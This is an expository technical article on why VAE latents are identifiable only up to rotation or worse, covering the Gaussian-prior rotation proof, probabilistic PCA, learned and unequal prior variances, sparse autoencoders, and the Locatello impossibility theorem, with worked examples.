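# Rotational Non-Identifiability in Variational Autoencoders, and Whether Sparse Priors Remove It

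## What are latents, features and identifiability?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each data point, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the data point from them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described the method, and researchers have since used it to generate new data and to look for the variables underlying existing data. When looking for these variables, they interpret latents one at a time. For example, if increasing latent 7 makes the reconstructed face smile, they label that latent "smile". Whether a good fit to the data could ever justify such a label depends on identifiability, the extent to which perfectly fitting the data determines the model's internals.

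The problem predates neural networks. Factor analysis, the classical linear model with Gaussian latents, leaves its factors free to rotate. Independent component analysis (ICA) removed that freedom by assuming independent, non-Gaussian latents (reviewed in Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). The problem returned with nonlinear models, where it is worse.

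### The model and its training objective

A VAE assumes that data arise in two steps. A code $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ comes from a distribution called the prior, and then a neural network $f$, the decoder, turns the code into a data point, with some noise on top:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x = f(z) + \varepsilon.$$

The prior here is the isotropic Gaussian, the standard choice. The latents are independent, each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their joint density depends only on distance from the origin. The prior has no adjustable parameters, so only the decoder learns how codes produce data. Kingma and Welling use a decoder with Gaussian noise for real-valued data and one that outputs the probability of each value for binary data.

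Nobody observes the codes. The model's predictions about data therefore come from averaging over every code that might have produced a given $x$:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

With a neural decoder, neither this integral nor the posterior $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, the distribution over codes given a data point, has a closed form. A second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior with $q_\phi(z \mid x)$. For each input it outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for every latent, and $q_\phi$ treats the latents as independent normal variables with those values. Kingma and Welling describe this diagonal posterior as a simplifying choice that their method does not require. The choice does have some influence on which axes a trained model ends up with.

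Training adjusts both networks to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability of the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p_\theta(x).$$

The expectation on the left measures reconstruction. With Gaussian noise it is, up to constants, the negative squared error between the input and its decoded version, averaged over codes that training samples as $\mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$ with fresh standard normal noise $\epsilon$. The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact formula:

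$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A latent with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the input. Posterior collapse is when a latent keeps these values for every input. A latent with $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds about 3.8 nats (natural-log units of information) to the KL term on that input, which better reconstruction has to offset. The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, so a perfect encoder makes the bound exact.

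The posterior mean is the average code given an input. In practice people use the encoder's output $\mu(x)$ for this mean and read it as the feature value. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared six VAE variants designed to make the latents independent of one another. As they strengthened the pressure toward independence, the sampled codes generally became less correlated, while the means generally became more correlated, with one variant as the exception.

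### What the label "smile" claims

A feature, as opposed to a latent, is one of the true variables that generated the data, such as how much a person smiles or which way the head points. Anyone who labels a latent is claiming that it matches a feature. Neuroscientists have relied on such matches. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, modelled the responses of macaque neurons to faces with a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the divergence term. They described its latents as interpretable factors such as gender or age and reported a strong correspondence with single neurons. A similar study of the human brain, *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, uses a FactorVAE, a variant with an added penalty on dependence between latents. The study treats the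 model's 24 latents as human-interpretable dimensions, and the model ranked first in a search for the most disentangled one.

Labeling latent 7 "smile" can imply several claims, which need different evidence. One is that the code as a whole carries information about smiling. Good reconstruction supports this, since reconstructed faces smile whenever the originals do. Another is that latent 7 controls smiling in this particular decoder, which someone has to check separately by moving latent 7 and seeing whether the mouth changes while the rest of the face stays the same. But people usually also mean something that reconstruction quality does not support: that smiling is one of the variables that generated the data, and that the model found it, so another model that fit equally well would have found it too.

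A small example shows why. Suppose smiling $s$ and head angle $h$ are independent standard normal variables, and one VAE has $z_7 = s$ and $z_8 = h$. A second VAE has

$$z_7 = \frac{s + h}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_8 = \frac{s - h}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and a decoder whose first operation undoes the mixing. Its latents are again independent standard normals, so it respects the prior exactly, and it produces the same faces with the same probabilities. Yet turning up its latent 7 makes the face smile and turn at once. Nothing in the data favours the first VAE over the second. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, draw a blunt conclusion: training vouches for the distribution over $x$, and the rest of what a VAE learns is in general "quite meaningless". This is too strong for some models, since restrictions on the decoder can narrow the possible codes a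 good deal, but it is right about single latents under a Gaussian prior.

In a disentangled representation, which the second VAE fails to learn, each latent responds to only one true factor. Disentanglement has no agreed formal definition, as both Locatello and colleagues and Hyvärinen and colleagues note. Locatello and colleagues start from the converse, that a change in one factor should change only one latent. A model with two latents that respond only to smiling meets the first definition but not the second. Disentanglement is a property of one trained representation, which may be disentangled by luck, whereas identifiability is a property of the model class and concerns whether the data could have led to a different representation.

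### Identifiability and its grades

Write $\theta$ for everything that specifies a generative model, here the decoder function and the prior. The model is identifiable if equal data distributions imply equal parameters:

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \theta = \theta'.$$

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a simulated coin. The computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no estimation method can distinguish these two cases from the tosses, however many there are.

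Strict equality is more than most uses need, so the literature relaxes it. A model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if equal data distributions imply $\theta \sim \theta'$. The relation collects the ambiguities that remain, and a smaller set of ambiguities means a stronger guarantee. (The parameters here are functions. Renumbering the hidden units of a decoder network changes its weights and leaves $f$ as it was, so it does not count.)

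Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, show how to work out which ambiguities a model has. Take two decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ that are one-to-one and reach the same set of outputs. Sending a code through $f_a$ and back through the inverse of $f_b$ gives a map from one latent space to the other, $A = f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$. The two models fit the data equally well exactly when $A$ maps the first model's prior to the second's. The remaining ambiguities are therefore the maps that both the family of decoders and the family of priors allow. In factor analysis, the linear decoder allows only linear maps and the fixed Gaussian prior allows only maps that preserve it, which leaves the rotations (including reflections, here and throughout). Linear ICA allows any prior with independent non-Gaussian latents, which leaves only reordering and rescaling.

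The table ranks four grades of guarantee from weakest to strongest, with two latents for the examples.

| What the data leave open | Form | Example of an equivalent code |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | $z' = A(z)$, possibly curved | Each point turns about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from it |
| Affine map | $z' = Mz + b$, $M$ invertible | $(2z_1 + z_2 + 3,\ z_2)$ |
| Rotation | $z' = Rz$, with $R^\top R = I$ | $\big((z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2},\ (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}\big)$ |
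| Signed permutation | Reordering and sign flips | $(-z_2,\ z_1)$ |

Deep latent-variable models with no further restrictions belong in the top row of the table, according to *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025). A fixed prior rules out some of the curved maps, but not all. For example, the swirl in the table preserves an isotropic Gaussian because it only rotates each circle centered at the origin.

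The middle rows require more assumptions. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) prove affine identifiability when the prior is a mixture of Gaussians with unknown parameters and the decoder is an invertible ReLU network, which is a function made of flat pieces. If the prior is the standard isotropic Gaussian, the affine freedom reduces to a rotation. A plain VAE can therefore reach the third row if its decoder is continuous, one-to-one and piecewise affine. The guarantee does not hold for arbitrary decoders. It also applies to the likelihood, whereas VAEs maximise the ELBO, a limitation that Kivva and colleagues acknowledge.

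Linear ICA is the standard example for the bottom row. It recovers the mixing matrix up to a scaled permutation, and *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable energy-based models, notes that whitening the data (making them uncorrelated with unit variance) removes the scale ambiguity. The order and sign of the latents remain undetermined. This doesn't matter to someone who labels latents after inspecting them, because they can label a latent "smile" whatever its position or sign.

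Which row suffices depends on the use. Rotations preserve distances and angles, so the third row is enough for finding which cells or faces lie close together in latent space. Interpreting individual latents requires the fourth. In the first row, even distances are unreliable. Syrota and colleagues trained a model from scratch more than once on gene-expression data and found similar clusters of cells each time, but the clusters were arranged differently relative to one another. They propose measuring distances along the surface that the decoder traces out in data space instead of relying on coordinates. Under their assumptions, the data determine these distances. In their experience, domain experts rarely assign meaning to the coordinates. That may hold in biology, but the face studies above depend on the coordinates.

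These guarantees all assume unlimited data and a true process that belongs to the model class. With finite data or a wrong assumption about the decoder, a model that is identifiable in theory can fail to recover the true latents.

### Scoring recovery

When researchers generate the data themselves they know the true latents and can check. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation between every learned latent $z_i$ and every true latent $s_j$, finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total, and averages the absolute values:

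$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i,\, s_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Because of the matching and the absolute value, reordering the latents or flipping their signs does not change the score, so a perfect score corresponds to the bottom row of the table, up to scale and offset. In a simulation with five latents, Khemakhem and colleagues report a score above 0.95 for a VAE that also receives a segment label for each data point, while an ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants did not recover the sources well.

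Middling MCC scores need careful interpretation. The rotated smile-and-angle model above scores 0.71, although each of its latents is an even blend of two features. An even blend of four features scores 0.5, and one of a hundred scores 0.1, so the same score can reflect different degrees of mixing depending on the number of features. Without true latents, one can still compute an MCC between two training runs, as Kivva and colleagues did for handwritten digits, but a high score then shows only stability, because both runs can learn the same wrong axes.

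### More features than dimensions

So far there has been a latent for every feature. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, language models among them, suspect that this fails there. The data are now activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces, and a feature is a direction in that space which carries some property of the input, such as its being in French. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. In the standard toy model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt, an activation vector $h$ with $m$ entries is a weighted sum of $d > m$ directions:

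$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. More than $m$ directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading along one of them picks up traces of others, an effect known as interference. The arrangement works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom clash. Take two non-negative features in a single dimension, with $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ signals the first and a negative $h$ the second, and confusion arises only when both are active. A decoder that clips negative values to zero thus recovers both almost perfectly as they grow rarer, while the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each.

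Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues point out that rotation can also produce them. If the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, each neuron mixes several features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore poor evidence for superposition.

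The usual tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a deterministic autoencoder with more latents than input dimensions, of which few are active for any input. In a common form it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + b_d,$$

and training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$, where the ReLU sets negative values to zero and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction. Unlike a VAE, an SAE has no encoder variance and no sampling, and its penalty on absolute values takes the place of the divergence from a prior. That penalty is sensitive to rotation, since turning a code changes the sum of its absolute values, so an SAE does prefer some axes to others. Interpretability papers often call its latents "features" outright, which takes for granted that the preferred axes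 are the true ones.

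## Why can the latents rotate under a Gaussian prior?

The second smile-and-angle model was one particular rotation of the first. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior every other rotation works just as well, whatever the decoder, and the proof takes a few lines. It starts from the density of the prior:

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-m/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\right).$$

The prior density $p(z)$ depends on the code $z$ only through its squared length. Multiplying $z$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$ preserves that length, since $\|Rz\|^2 = z^\top R^\top R z = \|z\|^2$, so $p(Rz) = p(z)$.

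From any VAE with decoder $f$, we can build a second one with decoder $f_R(z) = f(R^\top z)$, where $R$ is a rotation. The new decoder first undoes the rotation, so it produces the same output from $Rz$ as the old one did from $z$. This needs no extra capacity, because the first layer of an ordinary decoder computes $W_1 z + b_1$, and we only have to replace $W_1$ with $W_1 R^\top$. The weight decay penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, is unchanged because $W_1$ and $W_1 R^\top$ have the same sum of squares.

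The second model's data distribution is

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_R(x) &= \int p(x \mid R^\top z)\, p(z)\, dz \\
&= \int p(x \mid u)\, p(Ru)\, du \\
&= \int p(x \mid u)\, p(u)\, du = p(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line substitutes $u = R^\top z$, which introduces no extra factor because $|\det R| = 1$. The third line uses the symmetry of the prior. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) wrote out this argument for VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They did not claim it was new, but knew of no earlier formal statement.

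The proof uses only the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian prior. It holds for any form of noise, and the decoder need not be linear, smooth or one-to-one. A uniform prior over a ball would also work, although its latents would not be independent.

A code with $m$ latents can rotate through $m(m-1)/2$ independent angles, which gives one angle for two latents, 45 for ten and 496 for thirty-two. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, point out that a lucky initialisation can land near the true axes with two latents, but that this is far less likely with more.

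### What happens to the codes

The models differ in the codes they infer. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_R(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid R^\top z)\, p(z)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid R^\top z)\, p(R^\top z)}{p(x)} = p(R^\top z \mid x).$$

In other words, if $z$ is a draw from the first model's posterior, $Rz$ is a draw from the second's. Write $\bar z(x)$ for the posterior mean and $C(x)$ for the posterior covariance. The rotation changes them to

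$$\bar z(x) \to R\,\bar z(x), \qquad C(x) \to R\,C(x)\,R^\top.$$

The feature values that people read off the posterior mean therefore turn with $R$, although the distribution over $x$ stays fixed.

### When the ELBO stays the same too

VAEs maximise the ELBO and not the likelihood, so the proof needs one more step. The ELBO depends on the encoder, and the encoder has to turn along with the decoder. Suppose it does, so that $q_R(z \mid x) = q(R^\top z \mid x)$. A code drawn from the new encoder is an old code multiplied by $R$, the new decoder undoes the multiplication, and the expected reconstruction term comes out the same. For the divergence term, take a Gaussian encoder with mean $\mu$ and a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

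$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \log\det\Sigma - m\right).$$

Rotation replaces $\mu$ with $R\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $R\Sigma R^\top$. This preserves the length of $\mu$ and the trace and determinant of $\Sigma$, so the divergence is unchanged. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves the result for the β-VAE, where it still holds because β only scales the divergence. The paper concludes that the β-VAE objective alone does not favor the true factors over an arbitrary rotation of them.

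The theorem requires an encoder that can produce the covariance $R\Sigma R^\top$. The encoder can rotate the mean by absorbing $R$ into its last linear layer, but a standard VAE has a diagonal posterior covariance, and rotating a diagonal matrix usually creates off-diagonal entries. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) shows that a diagonal Gaussian posterior stays diagonal under every rotation if and only if all its variances are equal. If they all differ, only reorderings and sign flips of the latents keep it diagonal.

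For most rotations, a diagonal encoder cannot rotate with the decoder, so the ELBO drops. This is one reason trained models settle on particular axes. Jacobsen and Duraisamy overlook this when they state that rotations leave the ELBO unchanged whenever the prior is rotation-invariant. The proof they cite, by Rolínek and colleagues, rotates the encoder as well, which is generally impossible with their diagonal encoders.

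### The linear Gaussian model

With a linear decoder one can see the whole ambiguity in a single matrix product. Let

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x = Az + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I),$$

leaving out the mean of $x$. The columns of the loading matrix $A$ give the direction and strength with which each latent affects the data. This is probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, developed as a probability model behind ordinary PCA. Factor analysis differs only in letting each observed variable have its own noise variance. In probabilistic PCA, averaging over $z$ gives

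$$p(x) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; AA^\top + s^2 I).$$

The loadings appear only in the product $AA^\top$. Since $(AR^\top)(AR^\top)^\top = AR^\top R A^\top = AA^\top$, the matrices $A$ and $AR^\top$ fit the data equally well. Factor analysis has the same problem, because its separate noise variances do not involve $A$.

Counting parameters also shows that the rotation is undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that a square $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ unknown entries, whereas a covariance matrix, being symmetric, has only about half as many distinct entries. The exact shortfall is $n(n-1)/2$, the number of angles in an $n$-dimensional rotation. Tipping and Bishop give an example with 18-dimensional data on viruses. With three latents, the model has 54 loadings and a noise variance, but they count 52 free parameters instead of 55 because a rotation in three dimensions has three angles.

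Their maximum-likelihood solution shows what the data do determine:

$$A_{ML} = U(\Lambda - s^2 I)^{1/2} R.$$

Here $U$ holds the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix (the principal directions), $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the corresponding eigenvalues, and $R$ is an arbitrary orthogonal matrix. The data determine the subspace that the latents span and the variance along each direction in it, but not where the latent axes point. Tipping and Bishop set $R = I$ "for simplicity", and they remark that an iterative fit can stop at any $R$. The directions of the columns of a fitted $A$ therefore depend on either a convention or the fit's starting point, which matters to anyone who reads those columns as features.

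### A worked example

Let two features generate two measurements with $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and noise variance 1. The first feature affects only the first measurement, and does so twice as strongly as the second feature affects the second measurement. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AR^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

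Multiplying out confirms that $AA^\top$ is still $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so both models assign the data the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \mathrm{diag}(5, 2))$.

For the codes, Tipping and Bishop give the posterior in closed form. Its mean is $M^{-1}A^\top x$ and its covariance is $s^2 M^{-1}$, where $M = A^\top A + s^2 I$. In the original model $M = \mathrm{diag}(5, 2)$. For the data point $x = (2, 0)$ we have $A^\top x = (4, 0)$, and the posterior mean is $(4/5,\, 0) = (0.8,\, 0)$. The rotated model has

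$$M_R = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (AR^\top)^\top x = (2.83,\, 2.83),$$

which gives a posterior mean of $(0.57,\, 0.57)$, exactly $R$ times the old one.

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the data | diag(5, 2) | diag(5, 2) |
| Log density at (2, 0) | −3.39 | −3.39 |
| Posterior mean for (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Posterior mean for (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
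| Posterior variances | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Posterior covariance between the latents | 0 | −0.15 |
| Reconstruction of (2, 0) from the posterior mean | (1.6, 0) | (1.6, 0) |

After the rotation, a data point that reflects only the first feature changes both latents by the same amount, and one that reflects only the second changes them in opposite directions. Neither latent corresponds to a single feature, although the fit and the reconstruction are exactly the same as before.

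A diagonal encoder cannot reproduce the posterior covariance of −0.15. If both features had strength 2, the posterior variances would both be 0.2 and the covariance would stay at zero for every $R$, so an ordinary VAE could rotate its latents freely without increasing its loss. Rolínek and colleagues trained a linear β-VAE on a case of this kind, with two generating factors spread evenly over a square, and four restarts produced four differently rotated codes.

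The latents are independent in both models, although the rotated model's posterior means are correlated across the dataset (at 0.23) and the original model's are not. In the rotated model, the positive covariance between the means exactly cancels the negative covariance within each posterior, so the correlation between the means does not show that this model is wrong. One could still adopt a rule of preferring the model with uncorrelated means, which here picks $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, as does Tipping and Bishop's choice of $R = I$.

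If the true loadings were $AR^\top$ instead, the data would have the same distribution, so the rule would still return $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, which would be wrong. Whether uncorrelated means indicate the true features therefore depends on the loadings, which the analyst is trying to learn.

### Learning the prior's covariance

Since the trouble comes from the prior's symmetry, an obvious remedy is to let the model learn a less symmetric Gaussian. Features in the world are often correlated anyway, so a learned covariance matrix may also look more realistic. It makes the ambiguity worse. Let the prior be $\mathcal{N}(0, S)$ and call the loading matrix $W$. Then

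$$p(x) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; WSW^\top + s^2 I).$$

For any invertible matrix $B$, replace $W$ by $WB^{-1}$ and $S$ by $BSB^\top$:

$$(WB^{-1})(BSB^\top)(WB^{-1})^\top = WSW^\top.$$

The distribution of the data is the same, but $B$ can now stretch and shear the latents as well as rotate them. The model therefore drops from the rotation row to the affine row in the hierarchy of guarantees. Rolínek and colleagues note that a plain linear autoencoder, which has no prior, has the same freedom, because its encoder can apply any invertible map and its decoder can apply the inverse. A Gaussian prior with a free covariance does not reduce this freedom.

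In the running example, take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original latents were independent and the new ones have a prior correlation of 0.71, yet the data still have covariance $\mathrm{diag}(5, 2)$. A correlation that a model learns in this way is therefore not evidence that the underlying features are correlated. Conversely, choosing $B = S^{-1/2}$ turns any full-rank covariance $S$ into the identity, so every model with a learned Gaussian prior is exactly equivalent to one with an isotropic prior, whose latents can be rotated.

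All of this also holds for nonlinear decoders. A neural decoder can absorb $B^{-1}$ into its first-layer weights, just as it absorbed $R^\top$, and a learned prior mean into its first-layer bias. The ELBO also stays the same if the encoder can represent the transformed posterior, because applying the same invertible linear map to two Gaussians does not change the KL divergence between them.

### Giving each latent its own variance

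A smaller change is to keep the latents independent but give them different prior variances, $S = D = \mathrm{diag}(d_1, \dots, d_m)$. This prior is longer along some axes than others, so rotating it changes the distribution, and the proof at the start of the section no longer applies. Whether this fixes the latent axes depends on whether the decoder can rescale its inputs.

Ordinary decoders can. Divide each latent by its prior standard deviation, rotate, and multiply the standard deviations back in:

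$$B = D^{1/2} R D^{-1/2}, \qquad BDB^\top = D^{1/2} R R^\top D^{1/2} = D.$$

The map $B$ mixes the latents as thoroughly as $R$ does and preserves the unequal prior exactly, so the unequal variances only set the units of the latents and don't pick out preferred axes. With $D = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and the 45-degree rotation, the first new latent is $0.71 z_1 - 1.41 z_2$ and the second is $0.35 z_1 + 0.71 z_2$. They are independent, with variances 4 and 1, matching the prior.

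If the decoder cannot rescale the latents, however, because the columns of $W$ must be perpendicular and of unit length, then the prior has to set the variances, and $WDW^\top$ is the eigendecomposition of a covariance matrix. When the $d_j$ all differ, this decomposition determines the columns up to order and sign. The resulting axes are the principal directions of the data, and they match the features only if the features themselves act in perpendicular directions with different strengths. The true loadings $AR^\top$ imagined above have columns $(1.41, -0.71)$ and $(1.41, 0.71)$, which are not perpendicular, so the constrained model would miss them. If the decoder can rescale, an analyst can still impose perpendicular columns after fitting, but the axes then come from that convention rather than the fit.

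Experiments with unequal variances have had mixed results. Mathieu and colleagues trained β-VAEs on synthetic images of simple shapes. They either set the prior variances from the dataset's principal components or let the model learn them. For a given reconstruction loss, both versions scored higher on disentanglement than the isotropic prior, and the learned variances scored highest. The scores varied widely among the 100 networks they trained for each setting.

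This gain is hard to attribute to the objective. Dividing every latent by its prior standard deviation turns such a model into an isotropic one with the same ELBO, and a diagonal encoder stays diagonal. The gain more likely came from training, because the effects of initial weights and step sizes depend on the scale of the latents. Mathieu and colleagues' intuition is different. They suggest that if the encoder adds equal noise to every latent, a latent with a wider prior can hold more information and will tend to capture something important. However, this requires an encoder that cannot adjust the noise separately for each latent, and standard encoders can. They also acknowledge that an important direction found this way need not be a true factor.

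Jacobsen and Duraisamy got a less encouraging result on simulated flow through a porous medium, using three latents for three physical parameters. In 15 runs, they replaced the standard normal prior with a Gaussian that was not rotation-invariant. The models reconstructed the flow fields accurately, and the inferred codes had several clusters, as the true parameters did, but the latent axes did not align with those parameters. The true parameters were far from Gaussian, so the model was misspecified and the experiment was not a clean test of the theory. Still, a fixed set of unequal variances was evidently not enough to align the latents, even though the data had plenty of non-Gaussian structure that could have guided the alignment.

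## What do the impossibility results prove?

If the decoder can be any function, no prior with independent, continuous latents fixes the axes. Locatello and colleagues proved this in the theorem people usually mean when they call unsupervised disentanglement impossible, where "unsupervised" means learning from the data $x$ alone, with no labels for the factors. The theorem covers a Gaussian prior with unequal variances, whose latents can mix because the prior is still a stretched sphere. It also covers a Laplace prior, even though a 45-degree turn changes the joint density. The latents of a Laplace prior are independent with density proportional to $e^{-|z|}$ (at unit scale), so the contours of the joint density are diamonds with their corners on the axes, and the turn moves those corners.

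### The theorem

Let $m > 1$, and let $z$ have any distribution $P$ with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^m p_i(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the support of $z$ (the set of values it can take) onto itself such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i, j,$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u \text{ in the support.}$$

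The first condition means that every new latent depends on every old one, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The inequalities in the second condition compare vectors entry by entry, so $f(z)$ has the same joint distribution as $z$. The new latents are therefore independent of one another, as the old ones were.

The only assumption is that the density factorises. We need the decoder only to draw the consequence. As with rotations, a second model with latents $\hat z = f(z)$ and a decoder that first undoes $f$ gives the data the same distribution. If a method returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$, that representation is completely entangled with respect to $\hat z$. The method uses only $x$, so it would have returned the same representation if the second model had generated the data, and that representation would have been wrong.

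The impossibility results prove that no method can succeed on every possible generating process, though a particular method may still succeed on a particular data set. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that more data would not remove this impossibility, in contrast to supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier is consistent given unlimited examples.

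### Gaussianise, rotate, transform back

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of latent $i$ and $\Phi$ that of the standard normal distribution.

1. Turn each latent into a Gaussian, separately: $g_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$. The value $F_i(z_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ makes a uniform variable standard normal. Since the latents are independent, $g$ has an isotropic Gaussian distribution.
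2. Rotate: $g' = Rg$, where $R$ is an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The distribution of $g'$ is still isotropic Gaussian.
3. Transform back: $z'_i = F_i^{-1}(\Phi(g'_i))$. Each latent regains its original distribution, and the latents stay independent because each depends on only one entry of $g'$.

Writing $h_i$ for the function in the first step, the whole map is $f(z) = h^{-1}(R\,h(z))$, and the chain rule gives

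$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} = R_{ij}\,\frac{h_j'(z_j)}{h_i'(f_i(z))}.$$

The slopes $h'$ are positive almost everywhere, so the derivative is nonzero whenever $R_{ij}$ is. Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many maps from the reflections $R = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries all equal one another. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix with no zero entries.

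For example, suppose two unit-scale Laplace latents have the code $(2, 0)$, and we use the 45-degree rotation from the previous section. For positive values the Laplace cumulative distribution is $F(z) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-z}$, so $F(2) = 0.932$, and the matching normal value is 1.49. The second latent is at its median, so it stays at 0. Rotating $(1.49, 0)$ gives $(1.06, 1.06)$. Since $\Phi(1.06)$ is about 0.855, converting back to Laplace values gives $(1.23, 1.23)$. The table shows the same steps for a few other codes.

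| Original code | As Gaussians | After rotation | Transformed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.49, 0) | (1.06, 1.06) | (1.23, 1.23) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1.49) | (−1.06, 1.06) | (−1.23, 1.23) |
| (4, 0) | (2.36, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | (2.35, 2.35) |
| (2, 2) | (1.49, 1.49) | (0, 2.11) | (0, 3.36) |

The map is curved, so doubling the input from $(2, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$ does not quite double the output. This curvature preserves the distribution. An ordinary rotation would send $(2, 0)$ to $(1.41, 1.41)$, where the joint density is 0.015 instead of 0.034, and because rotations don't change areas, nothing would offset the lower density. The curved map sends $(2, 0)$ to a point with density 0.021 and stretches the area around it by a factor of 1.60, which exactly offsets the drop.

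In the last row, the code $(2, 2)$, in which both features are active, becomes a code with a single active latent. Over the whole distribution, the entangled latents are exactly as sparse as the true ones, so a sparse code is no evidence that its axes match the true features.

The same three steps work for uniform latents, heavy-tailed latents or a different distribution for every latent. They fail for a spike-and-slab prior with exact zeros, under which each latent is zero with high probability and otherwise comes from a broad distribution. This prior has no density, and its cumulative distribution jumps at zero, so the first step cannot produce a Gaussian and the theorem does not apply as stated. Some ambiguity remains, because an unrestricted decoder can still rearrange the codes in which every latent is active while leaving every code that contains a zero unchanged. If the spike is merely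 narrow, so that inactive latents are close to zero but not exactly zero, the theorem applies in full.

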